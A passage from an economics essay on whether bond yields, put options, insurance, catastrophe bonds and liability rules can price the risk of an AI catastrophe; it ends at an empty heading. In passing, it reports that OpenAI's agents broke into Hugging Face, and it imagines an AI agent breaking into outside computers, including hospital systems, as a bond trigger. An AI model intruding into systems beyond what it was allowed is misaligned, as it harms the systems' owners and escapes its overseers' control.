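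Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that investors already expected short delays, given Anthropic's track record. If so, the share price reflected some of the cost of the company's caution before Amodei announced the delay, and the price change on 30 November would understate that cost. Arounian expected no material effect on revenue but thought that could change if the delay lasted longer. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

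## Do bond and option markets show any fear of AI catastrophe?

You can't tell from Anthropic's share price whether its buyers fear extinction, because extinction would make every asset worthless, so the risk of it doesn't change relative prices. That risk does lower what people will pay today for money next year. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of extinction cut the price of a bond that pays a dollar in a year from 95 cents to 93.1 cents, which raised its interest rate from about 5.3% to 7.4%. The bond market is therefore a better place than the stock market to look for fear that AI will kill everyone.

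### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that fear of extinction and hope of explosive growth should both raise the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become much richer. If either belief spreads, fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

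Economists express this with the Ramsey rule. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish included the chance of death in impatience when they gave the rule in an earlier blog post. If we separate the two, it is approximately:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

In the earlier formulas, γ measured how strongly people dislike risk. Here it also measures how much they dislike being poor in one year and rich in another. The table uses the blog post's values of 1% for impatience and 1 for γ.

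| What people expect | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| A strong boom | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Usual growth and serious danger | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |

A real interest rate of 6% could mean that people expect a strong boom or that they see a 3% chance of extinction every year, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the extreme versions of these futures "doom" and "bliss". An extra dollar is worthless in doom because nobody is alive to spend it, and in bliss because everyone already has all they want, so bond prices respond the same way to both.

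Chow and colleagues consider share prices a much more ambiguous guide than interest rates. Extinction risk lowers share prices, but faster growth may lower them too, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and its payoff grows at the same rate as the economy. If γ is 2 and investors want no extra return for risk, raising growth from 2% to 5% cuts the share's value from $133 to $67. If γ is 1, growth has no effect on the value.

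Their evidence for the link between interest rates and growth comes mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the sample is small, the periods overlap, and the four economies tend to grow and slow together. To get more data, they also used professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds, and found a similar relationship. Some earlier economists had found a weak or even negative relationship, but they used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

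### How much fear could today's rate contain?

Long-term real rates were low when the blog post appeared. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%, so a buyer who held it to maturity would get back about 30 pence of purchasing power for each pound invested. People who expected catastrophe or great prosperity within 50 years would be unlikely to accept those terms. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong.

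Rates have risen since then. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He said the bond market still looked nothing like it would if investors shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation, and thought companies borrowing to build data centres were probably adding to it. He also conceded that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

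Modest extinction risks are equally hard to detect. The table shows how much each end of Amodei's range of 10% to 25% would add to real interest rates if investors fully believed it and nothing else changed.

| Chance of extinction | Added to the 10-year rate if the danger falls within 10 years | Added to the 30-year rate if the danger falls within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
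| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |

The American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. That rise was larger than the one a 25% chance of extinction would cause. Investors could therefore agree with Amodei without this being detectable in the 30-year rate. Low rates are better evidence that investors do not think extinction is likely within a decade.

Even that evidence weakens if investors also fear a survivable catastrophe, because people save more when they expect hard times. The table uses the earlier example of a bond that pays $100 next year, with γ set to 2.

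| Chance of extinction | Chance of a disaster that halves consumption | Price of the bond | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $95.00 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0% | $94.05 | 6.3% |
| 0% | 1% | $97.85 | 2.2% |
| 3% | 1% | $95.00 | 5.3% |

Investors who saw a 3% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of the survivable disaster would pay the same price for the bond as investors who saw no danger. An ordinary interest rate could therefore mean that investors are unworried, or that they have two large fears whose effects on the bond's price cancel out.

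### Did people save less when they feared nuclear war?

The formula assumes that people who expect to die save less. The Cold War offers an earlier test, since millions of people then thought a nuclear war might kill them. Chow and colleagues mention a small set of studies that found lower saving among people who thought nuclear war more likely. These findings are consistent with their argument, but they consider the studies severely limited for this purpose. People who feared war may also have differed from other people in income or temperament. And if only some people save less, others may lend more, leaving the interest rate almost unchanged.

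A study of the Cuban missile crisis found that shares did worse if a company had its headquarters in a city that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. This is evidence that investors priced a survivable catastrophe, because the location of a company's headquarters would not have mattered if they had feared only extinction.

The best evidence on how expected lifespan affects saving and investment comes from individual illness. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people with access to it saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

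These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a patient with a diagnosis knows far more about her own prospects than an investor knows about AI. She may also save to leave money to her children. Extinction would kill them too, so it should discourage saving even more than illness does, if people believe in it.

### What happened to bonds when AI companies released new models?

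Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, such as central bank policy and government borrowing. Economists can filter out some of these influences by looking only at changes around AI news. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. In their first study, Andrews and Farboodi examined major model releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after.

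A July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) extended the sample to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.10 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted about six weeks. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outside experts had early access to the models.

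To identify which releases were good news about AI progress, they used a Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

Thirty releases is a small sample, and bond yields move every day for other reasons. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often those dates produced equally large moves. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities.

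| Releases | Days before and after | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |

The probabilities for the 13 other releases were all above 70%, so they show no sign of an effect. The second test is harder to pass partly because it could not include releases after 7 July 2025.

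The evidence that yields fell around good news is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, when American tariff announcements were also moving markets. Andrews and Farboodi had ended their first sample in 2024 to avoid that problem. In the revision, they checked each period separately and found that yields fell around good news in all of them, though each contained too few releases for a precise estimate. Dropping any two or three releases did not change the direction, but in some cases the result was no longer statistically significant.

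Yields fell around good news about AI, whereas they should have risen if investors thought that better AI made extinction more likely. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, reduced the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points, or did some of each. They point out that these are large changes. Multiplied by 30 releases, the changes come to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

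The larger total is hard to believe. The yearly probability of doom or bliss could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high, and a yearly probability of 2.93% means a 59% chance within 30 years. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in the formula that rate also includes impatience and growth. Both figures could be right if investors became less fearful around each release and more fearful again in between, or if fear of a survivable disaster was holding the rate down.

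Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether doom and bliss could be the whole explanation. A change in the probability of either would not change the price of ordinary government bonds relative to inflation-linked ones, but around the releases that relative price rose for long-term bonds. Investors must therefore have also changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the analysis to models that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields rose around releases of these open models and fell around releases of closed ones. In the simple model, the rise could mean that investors expected open models to spread either prosperity or danger, so his result is ambiguous in the same way as a high interest rate.

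### Can AI raise growth and lower interest rates?

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average person, who becomes richer when the economy does. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which people differ. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe debt falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. With 11% growth, γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the Ramsey rule would give a real rate of 12%.

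Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. If the people who buy safe bonds own few shares, and AI makes their work less valuable, they may consume less even while the economy booms. If they expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, we put −1% into the formula instead of 11%, and the real interest rate is zero.

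Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had anticipated this objection in their blog post. They argued that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, so a small elite that expected to become far richer would still push interest rates up by trying to borrow and spend more now. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

The dispute depends on how easily shareholders can borrow. In Maresca's model, the extra return on shares over safe debt grows from 6% to more than 20%. Anyone who could borrow at near-zero interest would be tempted to buy shares with the money, and if enough people did, interest rates would rise. For the gap to last, shares must be very risky or shareholders must be unable to borrow much more. Both are plausible for AI companies, whose profits are hard to predict. Maresca's result makes low interest rates much weaker evidence that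 investors expect nothing unusual from AI, though it doesn't prove that AI will lower rates.

There are other explanations for the fall in yields around releases:

- Rich households may save much of what they gain from AI and put part of it into safe bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against an American default.
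- Investors may accept a smaller extra return for tying up their money in long-term bonds. The investment firm PIMCO estimates that this accounts for about half of the fall.
- Investors may have become more afraid of a catastrophe that they would survive.

Fear of a survivable catastrophe matters most here, and even a small increase in it would affect interest rates. If the disaster would halve consumption and γ is 2, raising its yearly probability by 0.033 percentage points, or 1 in 3,000, lowers the real interest rate by 0.10 percentage points. Chen's model, in which investors buy AI shares as a hedge, relies on a similar fear, and Andrews and Farboodi note that such a fear could raise bond and share prices together. They found little systematic change in the S&P 500 or in the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. But share prices are so volatile that a small effect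 could easily go unnoticed.

The bond study therefore provides no evidence that new AI models made investors more afraid of extinction. The fall in yields could mean that investors became more afraid of poverty or of a disaster that leaves survivors, but it could also have causes that don't involve fear.

### Should people who fear AI buy put options?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who worry about AI should bet on their beliefs. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he recommends put options, which pay their holder when an asset's price falls below an agreed level. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts whose agreed level is far below the current price, while keeping other savings in ordinary investments. He claims that few worried people do this, and suspects that they don't really expect things to be so bad.

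Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argued that betting against shares would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of visible trouble before the catastrophe. Share prices would fall during that period, and the owner of a put option could collect long before everyone died.

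Suppose a share in a fund that holds AI companies costs $100. An investor can pay $1 for a put option that lets her sell a share for $70 in a year. She could also sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it now and buying it back later.

| What happens | Price of the share in a year | Gain from the put, after its cost | Gain from selling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $150 | −$1 | −$50 |
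| Visible crisis | $40 | +$29 | +$60 |
| Sudden extinction | None | Nobody left to collect | Nobody left to collect |
| Nothing unusual | $105 | −$1 | −$5 |

Chivers is right that selling short would be a terrible idea if a boom is likely. But his argument doesn't apply to puts, because in a boom the buyer of a put would lose only $1 and would make far more than that on the rest of her savings.

Sudden extinction doesn't count against buying the put either. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen points out that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has not consumed any less. The decision therefore depends on the visible crisis, in which the put pays $30. Since the put costs $1, the buyer breaks even on average if the probability of a crisis is about 3.3%.

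Two people who both see, say, a 5% chance of an AI disaster in the coming year can still disagree about whether the put is worth buying.

| | Chance of a visible crisis | Chance of sudden extinction | Average payoff from a $1 put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a warning first | 4% | 1% | $1.20 |
| Expects little warning | 0.5% | 4.5% | $0.15 |

A person who expects a warning should buy the put, while one who expects little warning would lose 85 cents on average by buying it. Someone who doesn't buy puts doesn't expect to profit from a visible crisis, but she may still think AI is dangerous.

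Cowen finds it absurd to expect little warning of an AI takeover. When a commenter told him that AI will already control all infrastructure by the time anyone worries about a takeover, he replied that the commenter was already worried. He argued that as problems such as cyberattacks multiply, other people and the markets should notice them too. He also asked why the worrier holds the view so strongly if the evidence won't persuade anyone else.

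This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could see the danger coming, but it is less convincing against the claim that investors will see the danger and still not sell their shares. By the time Anthropic listed, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the prospectus had mentioned existential risk, yet investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Warnings may also persuade companies to spend more on AI for defence, which would raise the value of AI companies during the crisis in which the put was supposed to pay out.

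A put has value only if a crisis becomes visible, share prices fall far enough and the seller of the put can still pay:

average payoff = chance of a visible crisis × chance that shares fall far enough × chance that the seller pays × $30

Suppose the person who expects a warning thinks there is only a 50% chance that a crisis would push AI shares down that far, and an 80% chance that the seller of the put would then pay. Her average payoff falls from $1.20 to 48 cents, and she should keep her dollar. But the money would be worth more to her if the crisis also made her much poorer. If γ is 2 and her consumption halves, each dollar is worth four times as much to her, and the put is worth $1.92. Cowen's comparison with insurance is therefore sensible for people whose jobs and savings would suffer badly in an AI crisis, even if they expect to lose money on the puts.

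Many people who worry about AI have made the opposite bet. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says that the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia, and has paid off well. The blog Strange Loop Canon lists buying Nvidia shares as one of two common answers to Cowen's challenge. The other is that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. Cowen isn't satisfied with a list of shares people own, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong. Buying Nvidia shows that these people expected AI to become more capable, but someone who expected no danger could have bought the same shares.

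### When will it happen?

Most people who worry about an AI crisis don't know when it would come. Cowen says uncertainty about timing is no reason to avoid puts if the evidence of coming trouble is growing, and that nobody needs a ten-year option. An investor can buy a new one-year put every year.

That works if the crisis is likely soon. But suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of a visible crisis in the next 20 years, or about 0.5% a year. A put that costs $1 then pays 15 cents on average. Even if the crisis would halve her consumption, making each dollar four times as valuable to her, the put is worth only 60 cents to her, so she can reasonably refuse to buy it even if she takes the danger very seriously.

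The speed of the fall also matters. Suppose the share loses a quarter of its value every year, falling from $100 to $75, then about $56, then about $42. An investor who buys a put each year with an agreed level 30% below the current price collects nothing, because the share never falls 30% in one year, even though it loses 58% over the three years. She could choose a higher agreed level, but that put would cost more.

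Cowen also answered several objections from the podcast host Rob Wiblin. By Cowen's account, one was that people don't know which shares to bet against. Cowen replied that if the choice of shares matters so much, the danger can't be much of a threat to the whole economy. He is right about a general collapse, because a put on a broad index would pay. But a crisis could instead ruin some companies and enrich others. If an AI system caused a disaster and customers rushed to a safer developer, a put on the whole market might pay nothing while a put on the right company paid a great deal.

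Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect explosive growth or extinction could instead bet that real interest rates will rise. They estimate that if the market is wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 58% of its value, and anyone who had sold it short would profit.

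This bet also depends on other investors noticing the danger while there is still time to collect. If they noticed but expected to survive, they might rush to buy safe bonds. Interest rates would then fall, and someone who had bet on a rise would lose money in a crisis where the owner of a put would profit.

### What the price of a put can reveal

The price of a put partly reflects what investors fear, whether or not people worried about AI catastrophe buy any. If a put that pays $30 in a crash costs $1, investors are paying about 3.3 cents for each dollar they would receive in that crash. This amount, called a state price, covers every possible cause of the crash, including a recession, a war or the discovery that AI companies will never earn enough to justify their spending. Fear of an AI catastrophe could account for anywhere from zero to all 3.3 cents.

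A sudden rise in the price of puts on AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that investors are worried about safety. Norway's wealth fund, for example, worries that AI shares are a bubble, which is as good a reason to buy puts as fear of a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon.

Fear of sudden extinction would make puts cheaper, along with other assets. A put that would otherwise cost $1 would cost 98 cents if investors saw a 2% chance of extinction.

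### Why nobody can bet directly on extinction

A contract on extinction itself would not work, because a bet needs an outcome that both sides can observe later and someone to pay the winner. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2040 would have a price of zero whatever people believed, because even a buyer who was certain of extinction could never collect.

The opposite contract would pay $1 in 2040 if humanity survives. Its owner could collect, but a perfectly safe bond maturing that year would pay $1 in exactly the same futures. The two must therefore have the same price, and we would learn nothing from the new contract that we can't already learn from the bond market.

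A loan comes closest to a bet on extinction, because the person who expects extinction receives her money first. Suppose she could borrow $100 for ten years at 2.75% above inflation. If humanity survives, she repays about $131 in today's money. If she sees a 25% chance of extinction within those ten years, her expected repayment is about $98, less than she borrowed. Chow and colleagues similarly suggest that philanthropists who think AI is coming soon borrow while rates are low and spend the money on AI safety.

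Most people can't borrow at the government's rate, and lenders want evidence that they will be repaid. Someone who fears extinction but can borrow only $50,000 has little effect on a market worth trillions of dollars, however sure she is. Interest rates mainly reflect the beliefs of people with a great deal of money to lend or borrow, so a small group could be right about extinction for years without affecting rates.

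## Could insurance, catastrophe bonds or new liability rules create a price?

No security on today's markets pays out only when AI causes a catastrophe, so market prices don't separate investors' fear of one from their views on growth, inflation and profits. Several proposals would create a separate price by making AI developers pay someone to carry the risk, or pay for imposing it. Each would put a sum of money on some part of the risk, which would test the claim that nobody can price AI catastrophe. That sum would make a developer more careful only if it depended on the developer's own conduct and was large enough to matter.

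### What an insurer needs

An insurer promises to pay for a loss in return for a yearly premium. It needs records of past losses to set the premium, customers who won't all claim at once, and enough capital to pay in a bad year.

Few AI-related losses have been recorded, and none came from a catastrophe. They have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada after its chatbot misled a customer, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's book settlement, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

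Losses from AI may also hit many companies at once, because thousands of companies rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million, and its investors want a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk.

| | Failures are unrelated | One flaw in a shared model hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $1 billion | $1 billion |
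| Capital needed for a very bad year | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Premium per company | $1.2 million | $11 million |

The average loss is the same in both columns, but the premium is about nine times higher if everyone claims at once. According to the blog post *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He worried about one faulty model causing thousands of claims, and a $10 trillion disaster would be far larger than that.

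### Exclusions and new cover

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. Not all insurers that can exclude AI do so. AIG, for example, obtained the right but said it had no current plans to use it.

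Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a customer's AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. That would pay at most a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's book settlement, and 0.003% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster.

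Experts disagree about whether the market for AI insurance will grow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem that needs new institutions. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims. Some of the warnings come from people with a commercial interest in new coverage. AIUC found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from policies that don't mention AI, and critics in the industry called such warnings part of a campaign for new insurance products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

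Insurance can make customers safer as well as compensate victims. The research group LawAI explains that an insurer gains from every accident its customer avoids, so it has reason to demand precautions. AIUC, for example, requires customers to pass regular tests of their AI agents. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. An AI insurer that can't see how its customers behave would also struggle to enforce precautions. Its policies might even make customers less careful, because they would no longer bear the full cost of an accident.

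For now, insurers can price operational failures and a small part of the liability that might ruin a company. Nobody sells a policy for a large AI catastrophe, so there is no premium for one.

### Estimating losses that have never happened

Insurers sometimes estimate losses from disasters that have no precedent. American terrorism insurance law requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One recent exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specified the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

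Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. A separate team of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would then repeat the exercise to gradually identify and examine disasters that nobody had imagined before.

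The method builds on a standard insurance model in which N is the number of disasters in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Over many possible years, the average yearly loss from each kind of disaster is its yearly frequency times its average cost. For example, the writers might describe two disasters, an attack on the power grid and an engineered epidemic.

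| Disaster | Yearly chance | Loss | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power grid | 0.5% | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Total | | | $2 billion |

If another underwriter put the chance of the epidemic at 0.1%, the total would rise from $2 billion to $11 billion. The terrorism exercise helps less with this problem because insurers are given the event and estimate only its cost. An underwriter can count the offices near a street corner in Atlanta, but has no similar way to estimate the chance that someone will use AI to start an epidemic.

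Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove this deep uncertainty. They expect it to improve on estimates based only on past events, which would put the cost of any new kind of disaster at zero. They also think it could calm exaggerated fears, because a disaster may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step leading to it. Both claims are reasonable, but an insurer would still want to charge much more in case its underwriters were wrong by a factor of ten.

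### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law divides the cost of an accident into layers.

| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
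| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first layer has a market price. The average yearly premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An insurer with no other costs would need about 450 years of that premium to cover one full $500 million payout. Insurers agreed to this price with very little history of claims. The largest set, from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, came to about $71 million.

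Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then each pays for damage that another owner's reactor may have caused. This gives them a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. But the system puts no price on damage above the cap. Damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, whereas the industry's limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims get paid faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

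CSIS relays an outline of an AI version, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A $20 billion pool would cover 16% of the cost of another Hurricane Katrina, but only 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster.

Copying the cap would be a mistake if the aim is to make developers careful. A cap in the billions barely weakens deterrence for a company like Shavell's judgment-proof utility, which had only $100 million to lose, but the $1.5 trillion AI developer has much more at stake. If it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and courts would make it pay, its shareholders face an expected loss of $10 billion. A cap of $20 billion would cut that to at most $200 million. The government could instead copy the layers without the cap, leaving each developer liable for everything it can pay.

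The nuclear scheme also depends on each accident happening at a single reactor that regulators already know about. An AI model may run inside thousands of companies at once, so an AI scheme would need rules for deciding whether a set of losses came from one failure and which developer's model caused them.

### An AI catastrophe bond

Investors outside the insurance industry have far more money than insurers do. Some of them already buy catastrophe bonds, which pay extra interest but lose some or all of their value if a defined disaster, such as a severe hurricane, occurs. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article published by AI Frontiers, propose bonds of this kind for AI. A bond with $100 million of cover would work like this:

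1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors pay $100 million for the bond, and the entity keeps the money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly sum, called a coupon, for taking the risk.
4. If the defined disaster happens, the entity uses the $100 million to pay for the harm, and investors lose their money.
5. If it doesn't happen before the bond matures, investors get their $100 million back.

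Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and hard to estimate, they expect investors to want four to six times that amount on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

With a coupon of 12%, the developer would pay $12 million a year. An investor who put in $1 million would have a 98% chance of earning $120,000 and a 2% chance of losing everything, for an average gain of about $98,000. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

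The bonds would create a real market price for a survivable catastrophe, but nobody could read the probability directly from it. Investors don't mind hurricane risk much because hurricanes rarely affect the rest of their savings. An AI disaster would probably hurt AI shares too, and it might make investors poorer just when they lost money on the bond. If it halved their consumption and their risk aversion (γ) were 2, each lost dollar would matter four times as much to them, and a 2% average loss would justify charging 8% even if everyone knew the odds exactly. Reti and Weil also suggest that a failure to sell the bonds would signal more danger than developers had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors found the contract confusing.

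Reti and Weil would reward safety by tying each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices. Suppose a better score halved the expected loss and cut the coupon from 12% to 6%. The developer would save $6 million a year on $100 million of cover, which is a two-thousandth of the $12 billion it could gain by rushing in the gentle race. Even $1 billion of cover would save it only $60 million. The bonds would have to be hundreds of times larger to change how fast a developer moves, unless a regulator made them a condition of operating.

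### Can a developer game the trigger?

The trigger is the event that makes investors pay. It can be a court judgment, a measurable event or the industry's total losses reaching a set amount. A court judgment is the most accurate, but victims might wait years for their money. An industry total avoids disputes over which developer was to blame, but a careful developer's bond could pay for a careless rival's accident.

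A trigger based on a measurable event pays out fastest but is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a bond pays when an AI agent breaks into more than 1,000 outside computers. It would pay if the agent entered 1,200 computers and did no damage, but not if it shut down 900 in hospitals. The developer may also control the logs that record the count. It would then have reason to report a break-in that was already public, so that it could collect the money, and to keep quiet about one that nobody else had noticed. Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into a protected account and a court later confirms who should receive it.

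A related proposal, for AI risk bonds, would let each developer write its own trigger before selling the bond. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand higher returns from developers with poor ratings. Supporters argue that no regulator could list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong, but investors could demand a higher return if a developer's trigger was vague or narrow. The proposal covers harm from present-day systems, such as confident false statements, and deliberately excludes extinction.

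That argument holds for vague triggers but fails for narrow ones. For investors who care only about averages, the return they need when nothing goes wrong is:

required return = safe return / (1 − probability of the trigger)

where both returns include the original money. If safe assets pay 4%, a bond with a 2% chance of being triggered has to pay about 6.1%, while one with a 0.1% chance has to pay only 4.1%. A narrow trigger protects investors, so they will accept less for it. A developer could therefore advertise a cheap bond as proof of its safety when it had merely chosen a disaster that would almost never meet the definition, and victims of other disasters would get nothing. To prevent this, someone other than the developer and the investors would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

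### Making rivals pay

Friedman's shared residual liability, under which rival developers cover the damages that a culprit can't pay, would raise much larger sums than these bonds. Suppose the $1.5 trillion developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its rivals are worth $5 trillion in total.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost now | With shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | $15 billion | $15 billion |
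| Its rivals' shareholders | $0 | $50 billion |
| Victims and taxpayers | $85 billion | $35 billion |

The developer still wouldn't want the $12 billion safeguards that halve the danger, because they would save its shareholders only $7.5 billion. But they would save its rivals $25 billion, so the rivals could pay the developer $5 billion to install them and everyone would be better off. This is the proposal's great strength, because rivals understand the technology better than most regulators and would have a financial reason to use that knowledge.

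The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will bear the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the culprit has exhausted its own money. The culprit would then lose as much as it does today, as the first row of the table shows. He notes that this might destroy a company whose expertise could prevent further disasters, so lawmakers may prefer to make rivals pay sooner. In that case, they could require the culprit to repay its rivals over time.

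Friedman would also charge riskier developers more, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. Those figures measure a developer's size much better than its caution. A developer that bought the safeguards would owe just as much under the formula, so its only reward would be whatever its rivals agreed to pay. It might even delay safeguards it would otherwise have bought, hoping its rivals would pay for them.

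Rivals that cooperate on safety might also use inspections to hold back a competitor, or agree to release products more slowly and charge more for them. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, but suggests that lawmakers add an explicit exemption to make sure.

A disaster would also reduce what rivals could pay. If customers and regulators turned against the whole industry, the $5 trillion might shrink to $2 trillion before any court ordered compensation. Victims would then be left with $6.5 trillion of uncompensated losses, even if the culprit paid its full $1.5 trillion.

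### Punitive damages after a near miss

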